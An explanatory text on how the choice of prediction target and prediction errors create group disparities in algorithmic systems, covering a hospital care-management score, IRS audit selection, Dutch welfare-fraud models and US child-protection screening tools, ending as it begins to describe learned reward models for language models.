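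It is debatable whether the hospital should look for the costliest patients. The programme aims partly to save money, which makes cost a reasonable label. But the evidence Obermeyer and colleagues review suggests that such programmes mainly prevent medical crises, and may increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost or illness would then be a better label. Ideally, the hospital would predict how much each patient would benefit from the programme. Illness is only a substitute for that, because the sickest patients might not benefit most.

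The model trained on total cost may show the effect of predicting the wrong target more accurately. The researchers trained it on this hospital's patients, whereas the company had trained the commercial score on a national sample. The cost model's top group was only 14.1% Black, compared with 17.7% for the commercial score, possibly because the cost model fit local spending better. This evidence is weak because the two figures come from different sets of patients.

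Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. That share would have been 18.3%, which is not significantly different, if the hospital had picked at random among patients with the same scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score.

Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the company that made the score. The company repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found that its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and kept the same inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

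### Fewer inputs with the cost label

Some organisations have only spending records to use as a label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the hospital data to test whether a developer in that position can do better by leaving out some of the inputs, as their theorem suggests. To protect patients' privacy, Obermeyer and colleagues had released artificial data generated to resemble the originals.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future cost. The larger one used 150 inputs, which covered patients' current health, past spending, age, sex and race. The smaller one used only the 128 inputs about current health. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model selected more of these patients, and more Black patients, regardless of how many places the programme had.

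Past spending predicts future spending well, partly because patients who have trouble getting care this year will probably have trouble next year. A model that isn't given past spending has to rely on illness, which is closer to what the hospital wants to know. But the researchers could confirm the improvement only because the data included patients' later health.

### Black taxpayers and IRS audits

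The cost score in the hospital study had almost no racial gap in its predictions of cost, so the study cannot show how much of a gap a better prediction of the recorded target would remove. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) can show this, using about 148 million individual US tax returns for 2014. The IRS audited 780,627 of these in its ordinary work, or about one in 190.

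The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated each person's probability of being Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. Turning those probabilities into audit rates by race is difficult. Suppose half of all taxpayers have an estimated 80% chance of being Black and the other half have a 20% chance. If the IRS audits 3% of Black taxpayers and 1% of everyone else, its audit rates in the two halves are 2.6% and 1.4%.

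One method counts a person with an 80% chance of being Black as four-fifths of a Black taxpayer and one-fifth of a non-Black one. In the example, it gives audit rates of 2.36% for Black taxpayers and 1.64% for others. The gap is 0.72 points instead of the true two because the method counts part of each Black taxpayer's audit as the other group's. The second method draws a straight line through the audit rates of the two halves and extends it to people with a 0% or 100% chance of being Black, which gives the correct rates of 1% and 3%. But it would exaggerate the gap if people with names and addresses typical of Black taxpayers faced more audits regardless of their own race.

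Elzayn and colleagues prove that the true gap lies between the two estimates if two conditions hold. The first is that Black taxpayers are audited more often than other taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second is that, among taxpayers of the same race, audit rates rise with that probability. Both conditions held among about 2.5 million taxpayers whose race appeared in North Carolina's voter records.

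The first method gives an audit rate of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for other taxpayers. The two methods together indicate that Black taxpayers faced audits at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Elzayn and colleagues found similar gaps in four other tax years between 2010 and 2018.

Most of the racial gap in audit rates comes from people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for workers on low and middle incomes. The credit is *refundable*, so the government pays out any amount above the tax owed. About 19% of taxpayers claimed it in 2014, and the average credit was $2,122. About 70% of the gap arises because the IRS audits Black claimants more often than other claimants. By the researchers' main calculation, only about a fifth arises because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as other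 taxpayers.

Computers choose most of these returns without using race, so examiners treating identical returns differently cannot explain the gap. Black claimants were more likely to have underreported large amounts of tax, but this does not fully explain the gap either, because they also had a higher audit rate than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

### Random audits and the oracle test

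To find out why, the researchers needed to know how much each claimant had underreported. Ordinary audits could not show this, because they produce selective labels and because most audits of claimants take place by post and cover only a few issues.

Suppose 100 claimants in a town wrongly claim a child and another 100 hide business income. If the IRS looks for wrongful child claims, its audits might find 60 of the first group and five of the second. A model trained on those audits would predict that hidden business income is rare, although both problems are equally common.

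Elzayn and colleagues therefore used five years of random IRS audits, 71,878 in all. Random selection solves the problem of missing outcomes because unaudited returns are, on average, like audited returns of the same type. The IRS samples some types of return more heavily than others, so the researchers reweighted the audited returns, much as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator does for patrols.

Unlike the random release of defendants, a random tax audit also gives a better label. The examiner looks for hidden income as well as wrongly claimed credits, so researchers can compare both targets on the same return. Examiners still miss some evasion, although research suggests that this is mainly a problem at the top of the income scale. Random selection also would not help if a taxpayer failed to answer the IRS's letters.

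Elzayn and colleagues used these returns for an *oracle test*, a simulation that selects people by the true value of a target. Because an oracle makes no prediction errors, any gap that remains must come from the target. They ranked claimants by the amount of credit each had actually overclaimed and selected the top 1.45%, about the share of claimants whom the IRS audits. They repeated this with underreported tax from all sources. Finally, they trained models to predict each amount from information the IRS has before an audit, and selected the same share of claimants by the predictions.

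| How the IRS selects claimants | Audit rate, Black | Audit rate, non-Black | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual practice | 3.00% | 1.04% | +1.96 |
| Perfect detection of overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | +1.08 |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | +1.75 |
| Perfect detection of all underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | −0.89 |
| Predicted underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | −1.26 |

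The objective determines which group is audited at a higher rate. If the system perfectly detected overclaimed credits, Black claimants would be audited at a higher rate than other claimants, but if it perfectly detected all underreported tax, they would be audited at a lower rate. Neither result involves a capability error. If the intended target is all unpaid tax, targeting overclaimed credits instead shifts the gap in audit rates by almost two percentage points.

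Prediction errors then widen the gap from about 1.1 points, under perfect detection of overclaimed credits, to about 1.8. More accurate predictions would therefore narrow the gap, but even perfect ones would leave more than half of it. In health care, by contrast, a better forecast of spending would not have helped Black patients.

These rates all come from the first method of estimating race, which tends to understate gaps. With the second method, the gap for overclaimed credits is 1.6 points under perfect detection and 2.6 with prediction. The gap for all underreported tax is still negative, at −1.3 and −1.9 points respectively.

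The IRS keeps its selection system secret, so the evidence linking these simulations to actual practice is indirect. According to public documents, the main programme for selecting claimants looks for people who do not qualify for their credits. The actual gap, 1.96 points, is close to the 1.75 points that the researchers' model of overclaimed credits produced. Audited returns also resemble those with high predicted overclaims much more than those with high predicted underreporting. Together, these findings are good evidence that the objective matters in practice, but they do not establish exactly how much of the gap it causes.

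### Why prediction errors fall unevenly

The study's published false alarms and misses show how prediction adds to the gap. The next table converts them into numbers of people per 100,000 claimants in each group.

| Claimants | Black | Non-Black |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect detection of overclaimed credits would select | 2,309 | 1,230 |
| The model selects from among these | 657 | 218 |
| The model selects from everyone else | 2,184 | 875 |
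| The model selects in total | 2,841 | 1,093 |

The model misses most of the largest overclaims in both groups and selects other people. Three-quarters of its racial gap comes from people whom perfect detection would not have selected. Some of them did overclaim, but by too little to be among the largest overclaims, which are all that perfect detection selects. About 86% of the returns the model selects overclaim some credit.

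The IRS's own measure of whether someone has wrongly claimed a child has a similar bias. Among claimants who had dependants and whom random audits found to be low-risk, it wrongly marked 5% of Black claimants and 3% of others as high-risk.

Missing information in another institutional record, the birth certificate, is one likely reason for the racial gap in audits. The IRS uses birth certificates to check whether an adult is related to the child on the return. For children claimed by Black taxpayers, the father's details were missing in 53.6% of cases, compared with 36.9% for other taxpayers. The mother's details were missing in around 15% of cases in both groups. A Black father who qualifies for the credit is therefore less likely to have a record that proves it. This fits the study's finding that the racial gap is especially large among unmarried men who claim dependants.

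Here the faulty record is an input to the model, not the label, so a better record could reduce capability error without changing the target. The IRS could also drop some inputs. Elzayn and colleagues took their own model and removed six important inputs that differed markedly by race. At the current audit rate, the model detected overclaims about as well as before, and the racial gap was substantially smaller. They do not conclude that the IRS could get the same result by dropping those six inputs, because its model is different.

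### Why the two objectives select different people

A wrongly claimed credit can cost the government only as much as the credit is worth, while the tax lost on hidden income has no such limit. In 2014 the EITC paid at most $6,143, to a taxpayer with three or more children.

Suppose one claimant wrongly claims children, which adds $5,000 to her credits and reduces her total tax bill by $6,000. Another hides so much business income that he appears poor enough to qualify, which gets him $3,000 in credits and lets him avoid another $15,000 in tax. An agency that looks for overclaimed credits will audit her first, but one that looks for unpaid tax will audit him first.

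The random audits show the same contrast. With perfect detection, returns selected for overclaimed credits averaged $8,191 in overclaimed credits and $9,595 in total underreporting. Returns selected for all unpaid tax averaged $3,909 and $22,578. About 80% of filers in the first group wrongly claimed a dependant, and about 86% of those in the second hid business income.

These problems occur at different rates among Black and non-Black claimants. Random audits removed a dependant from 26.6% of Black claimants' returns and 16.3% of other claimants' returns. But only 0.05% of Black claimants were among the 1% who had hidden the most business income, compared with 0.21% of others.

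The difference in dependants partly reflects the credit's rules. A child must live with the claimant for more than half the year and be related to them in one of several specified ways. Someone who helps raise an unmarried partner's child cannot claim that child, even if they live together. Marriage rates are lower among Black Americans, so more of them are likely to be affected by this rule. Claiming such a child may well be an honest mistake, but the audit system still counts it as an overclaim.

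Choosing an objective also means choosing whether to look for large errors or likely ones. Elzayn and colleagues trained other models to predict whether an audit would find an error of at least $100, rather than the size of the error. This increased Black claimants' audit rate relative to other claimants when the models targeted underreported tax, but reduced it when they targeted overclaimed credits. So two agencies that both say they target unpaid tax could audit rather different people.

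### The cost of looking for all unpaid tax

The strongest practical objection to changing the target is cost. An audit of a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS an average of $369.70 in examiners' time, compared with $23.09 for other claimants. Targeting all underreported tax instead of overclaimed credits would raise the share of business returns among the audits from 3% to 93%, and the average cost per audit from about $33 to about $345.

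With the researchers' predictive models, the average audit would find $10,164 in unpaid tax under the broader objective and $5,952 under the narrower one. The difference of about $4,200 is far more than the additional $312 in examiners' time.

But an agency with a fixed budget for examiners has to consider what each audit costs. Dividing those amounts by the average costs gives almost $180 of unpaid tax for each dollar spent on credit audits, and about $30 under the broader objective. If the agency switched completely to the broader objective, it could afford only about a tenth as many audits. The comparison is rough because it uses averages and assumes that the IRS collects all the unpaid tax it finds. Still, it explains why an agency that is short of examiners might prefer to audit people with children by post. The Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and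 Race* reports that the IRS itself says limited resources have pushed it towards simple audits by post.

In response, Elzayn and colleagues simulated an agency that kept its current share of business audits but ranked returns by total underreporting. Black claimants were audited more often than if the agency had changed the ranking without fixing that share, but the disparity stayed below its current level. Another simulation accounted for the higher cost of business audits and produced broadly the same pattern. The IRS might also reduce that cost by checking more business deductions by post. Elzayn and colleagues nonetheless accept that the IRS would probably have to conduct fewer audits of claimants in the short term.

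The cost figures also leave out the burden on taxpayers. About two-thirds of audits of EITC claimants take place before the IRS pays the refund, so those claimants go without the money until the audit ends. If a claimant doesn't reply in time, the IRS generally refuses the credit. Some people who are entitled to a credit never reply, and Black taxpayers fail to reply more often than others. An ordinary audit can therefore record an overclaim that never happened, adding label bias to records a later model might learn from.

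The cost calculation changes again if the IRS can move examiners between income groups. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, estimate that an extra dollar spent on audits yields more than $12 when the taxpayers are in the top tenth by income, compared with $5 when they are in the bottom half. The simulations by Elzayn and colleagues did not consider moving examiners in this way, because they held the number of audited claimants fixed.

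### Which objective is right

More data would not settle what the IRS should look for. One argument for targeting credits is their high error rate. Cohn (2026), in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*, reports that 26.5% of spending on refundable credits, about $28.1 billion, was improper in 2025, up from 21.9% in 2024. Someone who sees the EITC as a welfare programme may also reasonably want checks on who receives it, as with any other benefit. Finally, withholding a wrong payment is easier than recovering it later.

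According to Elzayn and colleagues, the high audit rate for claimants dates from a 1997 agreement in which the Clinton administration accepted stricter enforcement in return for Republican support for the credit's funding. Federal law requires the IRS to measure improper payments, so it must audit some claimants at random. The law does not require the agency to prioritize overclaimed credits in its ordinary audits.

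One argument for targeting all unpaid tax, not just overclaimed credits, is that a dollar of either costs the government the same. The IRS estimated the gap between tax owed and tax paid at $540 billion a year for 2017 to 2019, many times the improper payments on credits. Among people who claim credits, the broader target would also find more unpaid tax and put less of the audit burden on those who misunderstood the rules about children.

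Under that objective, non-Black claimants would face a higher audit rate than Black claimants. Someone who thinks each group should have the same audit rate would reject both objectives, as might someone who mainly wants to avoid auditing honest people. Elzayn and colleagues do not claim to have found the best policy. They note that an agency may also care about deterrence, transparency and how audits are distributed by income.

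The 1.08-point gap under perfect detection is target-specification error only if the agency's intended target is all unpaid tax. If the agency wants to find overclaimed credits, the gap is not an error. Prediction adds another 0.67 points, which are capability error under either target, so even a defender of the current objective has no reason to keep them.

### What the IRS has done since

Elzayn and colleagues first released their results in January 2023. That May, the IRS told Senator Ron Wyden that its own initial findings supported the existence of a disparity. It said it was considering whether to select returns for "broader tax issues" instead of focusing on overclaimed EITC.

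In September, IRS commissioner Danny Werfel announced three changes in a letter to Congress (Werfel, 2023). The agency would substantially reduce mail audits of people who claimed certain refundable credits. It had changed how its risk score used information about where children live, and early tests suggested this would find more money per audit and reduce the disparity. It would also test two new ways of selecting EITC returns and publish the results.

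Auditing fewer claimants reduces the number of Black taxpayers audited, but it does not by itself make selection more equal. If the IRS halved both groups' audit rates, from 3.00% and 1.04% to 1.50% and 0.52%, the gap would also halve, but a Black claimant would still be almost three times as likely to be audited.

*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), confirms that the number of EITC audits fell significantly and describes the two tests. One uses a machine-learning model that is still meant to find people who do not qualify for their credits, but should identify them more accurately. The other, which began in August 2024, selects returns that claim credits and may overstate business expenses.

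The first test addresses capability error. If the simulations are reliable, even a perfect version would leave a gap of about one percentage point. The second test only partly changes the target, because misreporting expenses is just one way to underreport business income. IRS officials told the inspectors that prioritizing larger businesses might reduce the share of Black taxpayers among those eligible for audit. Neither test had produced results by May 2025.

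The IRS, working with the Social Security Administration, has also filled in many of the parents' identity numbers missing from its records, especially mothers'. Black and Hispanic fathers' numbers are still missing more often than White fathers', which is the most harmful gap in the data.

TIGTA criticised the IRS for not deciding how large a reduction in the disparity would count as success, or what it would do once it knew the results. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office within the IRS that helps people in disputes with the agency, had also planned to check whether it served all demographic groups equally well, but its leaders had decided not to go ahead by May 2026, according to its *Determine Whether TAS Case Receipts and Outcomes Are Consistent*. People with low incomes still face many of the audits. Hood (2026),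 in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, reports that the IRS audits the richest and poorest taxpayers far more than those in the middle.

Results from the two tests will come mainly from returns that the new models selected, so the IRS will still need its random audits to learn how much unpaid tax the models missed.

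## Welfare fraud and child protection

The IRS can check its selection methods against random audits, but welfare offices and child protection agencies seldom have a check as good. An investigator who finds undeclared income still has to judge whether the claimant hid it or forgot to declare it, and much of the harm that children suffer happens at home without witnesses. Auditors of these agencies' systems therefore have to work mostly from the agencies' own records.

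### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. Between 2017 and 2021 the city used a machine-learning model to rank them by fraud risk and investigated roughly the 1,000 highest-ranked each year. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

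*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined and tested the model. The city gave the newsroom the model and its code but refused to release the training data. However, it accidentally included most of that data, without names or fraud labels, in the code of a web page.

Rotterdam's welfare fraud model used 315 facts about each person and learned from past investigations, which the city had labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The city had chosen some of those cases at random and others through anonymous tips or themed checks on a particular group, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. It also retrained the model every year and included cases the model had selected, which could create a feedback loop.

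This mixture can mislead a model even if every label is correct. Suppose men and women break the rules equally often. Investigators find a violation in 50% of cases that start with a tip and 20% of those that start with a themed check. If 80% of the women's cases started with tips, but only 20% of the men's did, the files will show violations in 44% of the women's cases and 26% of the men's. A model that learned these rates perfectly would rate women as much riskier than men.

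Rotterdam's training data was unrepresentative. About half of the people in it had a fraud label, compared with 21% of those the city investigated at random. Only 52 were under 27, although a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880. Yet age affected the scores more than anything else, and younger people scored higher.

To isolate the effect of a trait, Braun and colleagues made copies of the data that differed only in that trait and ran each copy through the model. When they changed only gender, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score in the top tenth. People with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch to score in the top tenth. The effects of different traits also added up, and the model put a migrant mother in the top tenth more than five times as often as a single Dutch man.

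Some groups may break the rules more often than others, so these differences are not errors by themselves. To check, the journalists needed the fraud labels, preferably those from the random sample, but the city withheld them. The city did accept that the model was biased and concluded that the language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background.

The evidence of capability error is more direct. Rotterdam's own evaluation found that the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. If random checks find a problem in 21 out of 100 people, checks on people the model selected would find one in about 32 out of 100, so about two in three investigations would still find nothing.

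A more accurate model would have reduced that number, but it would still have predicted whatever the city recorded as fraud. Rotterdam told the journalists that it wanted to discover unreported changes in people's finances or living situation quickly, so that nobody received too much or too little for long. Finding an honest mistake serves that purpose. If an official wants to find deliberate cheating, the same label has target-specification error because it also includes honest mistakes, and this is true even in the random sample.

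### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model that screened new welfare applications and sent suspicious ones to an investigator. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The model used only 15 facts about each applicant, none of which explicitly stated gender or ethnic background, and its design let people see how each fact affected the score.

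The recorded target was whether staff had considered an application "investigation-worthy". This is even further from fraud than Rotterdam's label, because it means only that staff thought someone should look more closely. The city admitted that its staff interpreted the term subjectively.

Amsterdam first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first version of the model:

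| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags among applicants not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags among flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants in the first three rows and against Dutch applicants in the last. The city chose to equalise the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

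It did this by reweighting the training data. Among applications labelled "investigation-worthy", it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse for the other applications. Before this, the model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. Afterwards the two rates were almost equal, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

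From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. The city wrote in the Dutch Algorithm Register that it would decide after this pilot whether the new method was better for residents. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased, but they were hardly more likely to find a problem than those under the old process. Amsterdam announced in November 2023 that it would shelve the project.

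Part of the failure was weak prediction, which had a simple cause. More than half of the applications in the training data were labeled "investigation-worthy", while staff had normally flagged only about 7% of recipients. A model trained on such data scores ordinary applicants too high. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have fixed this by raising the cutoff for an investigation, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

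### Equal error rates with doubtful labels

The table also shows that the labels differed between groups. Non-Dutch applicants who were not worth investigating made up 17.7/43.9 of their group, or 40%, so staff must have judged the other 60% worth investigating. The same calculation gives 47% for Dutch applicants. A good model should flag non-Dutch applicants more often if that difference is real, but not if staff were just quicker to suspect them. The city's reweighting did not settle which explanation was right, because it used the same staff judgements to decide which flags were wrong.

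Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 Dutch applicants and 100 of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. Reviewers recognise all 100 mistakes about Dutch applicants but only 50 of those about non-Dutch applicants, and uphold the other 50 flags. The records show twice as many wrong flags for Dutch applicants. A developer who adjusted the model until the records showed 100 wrong flags for each group could cause it to wrongly flag 200 non-Dutch applicants, because reviewers would recognise only half of those mistakes.

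If reviewers in Amsterdam behaved in this way, some of the apparent bias against Dutch applicants in the pilot would come from the reviewers, but the counts alone are not enough to determine whether it did. The adjustment needs outside information about how the labels are wrong, as do the statistical corrections for biased records.

A city can still equalise the share of each group that it investigates, which requires no labels. This limits how much of the burden of investigation falls on one group. But if the groups really differ, it also means investigating some people unnecessarily and missing others. The model's selection of people within each group would still depend on the old labels.

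### What the Allegheny tool predicts

The most closely studied system in child protection is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh introduced in August 2016. When someone reports possible neglect, hotline workers decide whether to send an investigator. The tool gives them a score from 1 to 20, based on county records about everyone in the household. State law requires an investigation if the report alleges abuse or severe neglect, so the tool does not affect those cases.

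*Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2017) explains how the developers chose the models' targets. Ideally, they would have followed reported children for two years without any intervention and recorded which ones were harmed. No agency has data on that outcome, which is the child-protection equivalent of the untreated outcome doctors wanted in the pneumonia case. Deaths and near-deaths were objective but too rare to model. The developers found only 21 children who had died or nearly died from maltreatment more than 50 days after an earlier report.

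They chose two substitutes. One model predicted whether the county would remove an investigated child from home within two years. The other predicted whether someone would report a child again within two years if the county did not investigate the first report. Workers saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the report.

The developers dropped the second target, repeat reports, in a new version in late 2018. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that repeated reports could come from custody disputes, and that Black children are most overrepresented at the reporting stage. The model of repeat reports also added nothing to the removal model's ability to identify children with hospital injuries. Dropping this target was a deliberate reduction in target-specification error, similar to the hospital score's change from cost to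 illness.

Caseworkers and a judge decide whether to remove a child, usually after an earlier decision to investigate, though removal is more serious than another phone call and requires a court order. In the data for the first version, 13% of investigated children went into foster care within two years, compared with 5% of the others. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, objects that the tool predicts the agency's future actions. The tool's scores also influence who gets investigated, and so which children the county later removes.

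Vaithianathan and colleagues, who developed the tool, call it a valid concern that such a model may predict how the system responds instead of the child's underlying risk. The county's public descriptions are less consistent. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (DHS, 2024) describes the target as safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal. But its public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says that the score estimates the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm". There, the county has renamed an official decision as the harm that decision is supposed to prevent. APPR did the opposite when it changed "criminal activity" to "criminal arrest".

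The audit also found that some inputs added little accuracy. Juvenile probation records were attached to 27% of reports about Black households and 9% of reports about other households. When the auditors removed these records and retrained the model, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. The county's rules for combining scores would have labeled 33% of Black households "high-risk", compared with 20% of other households. Neither result shows how much of the gap reflects real danger, because the AUC measures only how well the model predicts removal.

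### Hospital injuries as an outside check

To test whether the scores reflect more than the agency's behaviour, the developers compared them with records from Pittsburgh's children's hospital. Children who had ever scored 20 were 17 times as likely as children whose highest score was 1 to have a hospital visit for a physical assault, but only 1.4 times as likely to have one for an accidental fall. That contrast is hard to explain if high-scoring families simply went to hospital more often. However, the counts include visits before the report to the county, so in some cases the injury may have prompted the report.

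For the second version, Vaithianathan and colleagues looked separately at visits after a report. They calculated odds ratios, which compare the odds of a visit for high-risk children with the odds for other reported children. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Reason for the hospital visit | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.23 | 1.60 |
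| Suicide or self-harm | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 0.90 | 1.68 |

Cancer was meant as a placebo because maltreatment does not cause it, so a score that measures only the danger of maltreatment should not predict it. For all children, the ratio was 1.23, and chance could explain the difference from 1. Among non-Black children, however, the score predicted cancer about as well as it predicted abusive injury. Childhood cancer is rare, so the estimate is imprecise (95% interval 1.16 to 2.43), but it suggests that some of the link between the score and injuries in that group may come from differences in who uses the hospital.

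The injury ratios are also lower for Black children. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*, a summary from the developers' research centre, takes the tool's greater sensitivity to risk among white children as a sign that the system may be underprotecting them. A critic could say that the county removes Black children at lower levels of danger, which would weaken the link between their scores and injuries.

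The odds ratios do not show which of these readings is correct because they compare children only with others in the same group. Suppose injuries follow 10% of high-risk reports and 7% of other reports about Black children, compared with 8% and 4% for non-Black children. The odds ratio is then about 1.5 for Black children and 2.1 for non-Black children, yet high-risk Black children are injured more often than high-risk non-Black children. To test for label bias, researchers would have to compare injury rates among Black and non-Black children with the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did for illness.

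Even that comparison would depend on what hospitals record. In *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants*, 70% of the maltreated children had no documented injury before a doctor diagnosed the maltreatment. Most of the tool's cases concern neglect, which may never lead to an injury. Families also differ in how readily they take a child to hospital.

If researchers count only the injuries that doctors attribute to abuse, their results depend on whom doctors suspect. Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert (2012), in *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury*, found that English hospitals had coded 3.2% of young children's admissions for fractures or head and neck injuries as related to maltreatment. If doctors suspect poor parents more readily, the rate recorded for poor families is too high relative to others. Counting every injury avoids relying on doctors' suspicions but includes many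 accidents. Hospital data therefore provide good evidence that the Allegheny score tracks some real harm, but much weaker evidence about whether it treats groups equally.

### How caseworkers changed the outcomes

Hotline workers in Allegheny relied on more than the score when deciding whether to send an investigator. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a period when a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent an investigator in almost 60% of cases where the correct score was higher, and in about 30% of the others. The workers could still look up the original records and had heard what the caller said.

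The workers noticed when the software had miscalculated its prediction of removal or another report, which is encouraging evidence about capability errors. The study cannot show whether they would also notice when a correctly calculated score was a poor guide to harm.

Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, compared the workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a high score:

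| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The workers avoided most of the disparity that the tool would have caused on its own, but the gap was almost the same as before the county introduced the tool. The tool-only policy would investigate many more children, which may explain part of its larger disparity.

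An earlier version of the analysis found the tool more accurate than the workers, by 51.0% to 46.5%. After the county supplied corrected data, the workers were slightly ahead, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better. They also point out that the comparison measures how well workers predict the tool's targets, which the workers were not trying to do.

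A randomised trial in Colorado avoids that difficulty. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool that also predicted removal within two years. Between November 2020 and March 2022, teams of social workers could see the scores for a random selection of families. The researchers then followed 4,681 children through statewide hospital records.

Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small change that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Workers investigated more of the children who turned out to be in danger and fewer of those in better health. The total number of investigations did not rise, and workers did not investigate high-scoring children more often.

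Grimon and Mills suggest, from the teams' notes, that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and let them focus more on the current allegation, which the score did not include. If this explanation is right, a prediction of removal can help protect children even though removal is a flawed measure of harm, as long as workers treat the prediction as a summary of the file. This would not justify automatic investigations above a certain score.

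Random assignment also partly solves the problem with hospital records, because hospitals should miss about the same share of injuries in both groups. The result would be misleading if investigations made parents avoid hospitals, where staff must report suspected abuse. The result also covers only harm that leads to a hospital visit.

The trial provides less evidence about race. Workers with the tool investigated fewer Black children with low scores, and the researchers saw no clear increase in harm to them. But Black children made up less than 4% of the sample, so the trial could easily have missed such an increase.

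### New York's severe-harm score

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) chose a target closer to what a child protection agency wants to know. Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) reports that the agency has used a score since 2018 to identify children at high risk of severe harm, and now has six algorithms. Citing an investigation by The Markup, it says the original model uses 279 variables and learned from cases in 2013 and 2014 that ended with severe harm to a child.

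If the label does measure severe harm, much of the objection to Allegheny's tool does not apply here, because severe harm is not an agency decision. But someone still had to discover and record the harm. The annual disclosures required by city law do not describe the training data in detail, according to Defector, so outsiders cannot easily judge how the agency identified these cases or which ones it missed.

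The inputs raise a separate problem. They include the mother's age, the family's neighbourhood and whether a parent was abused as a child. One input records whether a parent is "unable/unwilling" to meet a child's basic needs, which puts a parent who cannot afford food in the same category as one who withholds it. Previous contact with ACS also counts, even if the agency found no abuse or neglect. An unfounded investigation can therefore affect a family's later scores, which could create a feedback loop even if every label were correct.

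ACS says the algorithms need no public oversight because they only decide which cases its staff review first. That argument is less convincing because reviews have consequences for families. The agency's technical audit found "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups", and Defector reports that ACS attributes part of this variation to genuine differences between the groups. Critics such as Stevie Glaberson, a former family defence lawyer now at Georgetown Law, reply that child welfare data will always reflect racial, poverty and disability biases.

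Both sides could be partly right, and predicting the recorded cases more accurately would not show how much of the variation is genuine. ACS could learn more by comparing hospital injuries among children from different groups who had the same score. It could also give teams the scores for randomly selected families, as the Colorado county did, and find out whether children in those families come to less harm.

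## Rewards learned from past decisions

The Allegheny tool predicts what officials will do, and caseworkers decide how to act on the prediction. Developers can also use past decisions to set an AI system's goal. A *learned reward* is an objective that developers estimate from examples of human judgements or decisions instead of writing it by hand.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied the standard method, which has three steps. People compare two responses that a language model gave to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to give the preferred responses higher scores. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

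Many reward models assume that the chance of someone preferring response i to response j is

1/(1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)))

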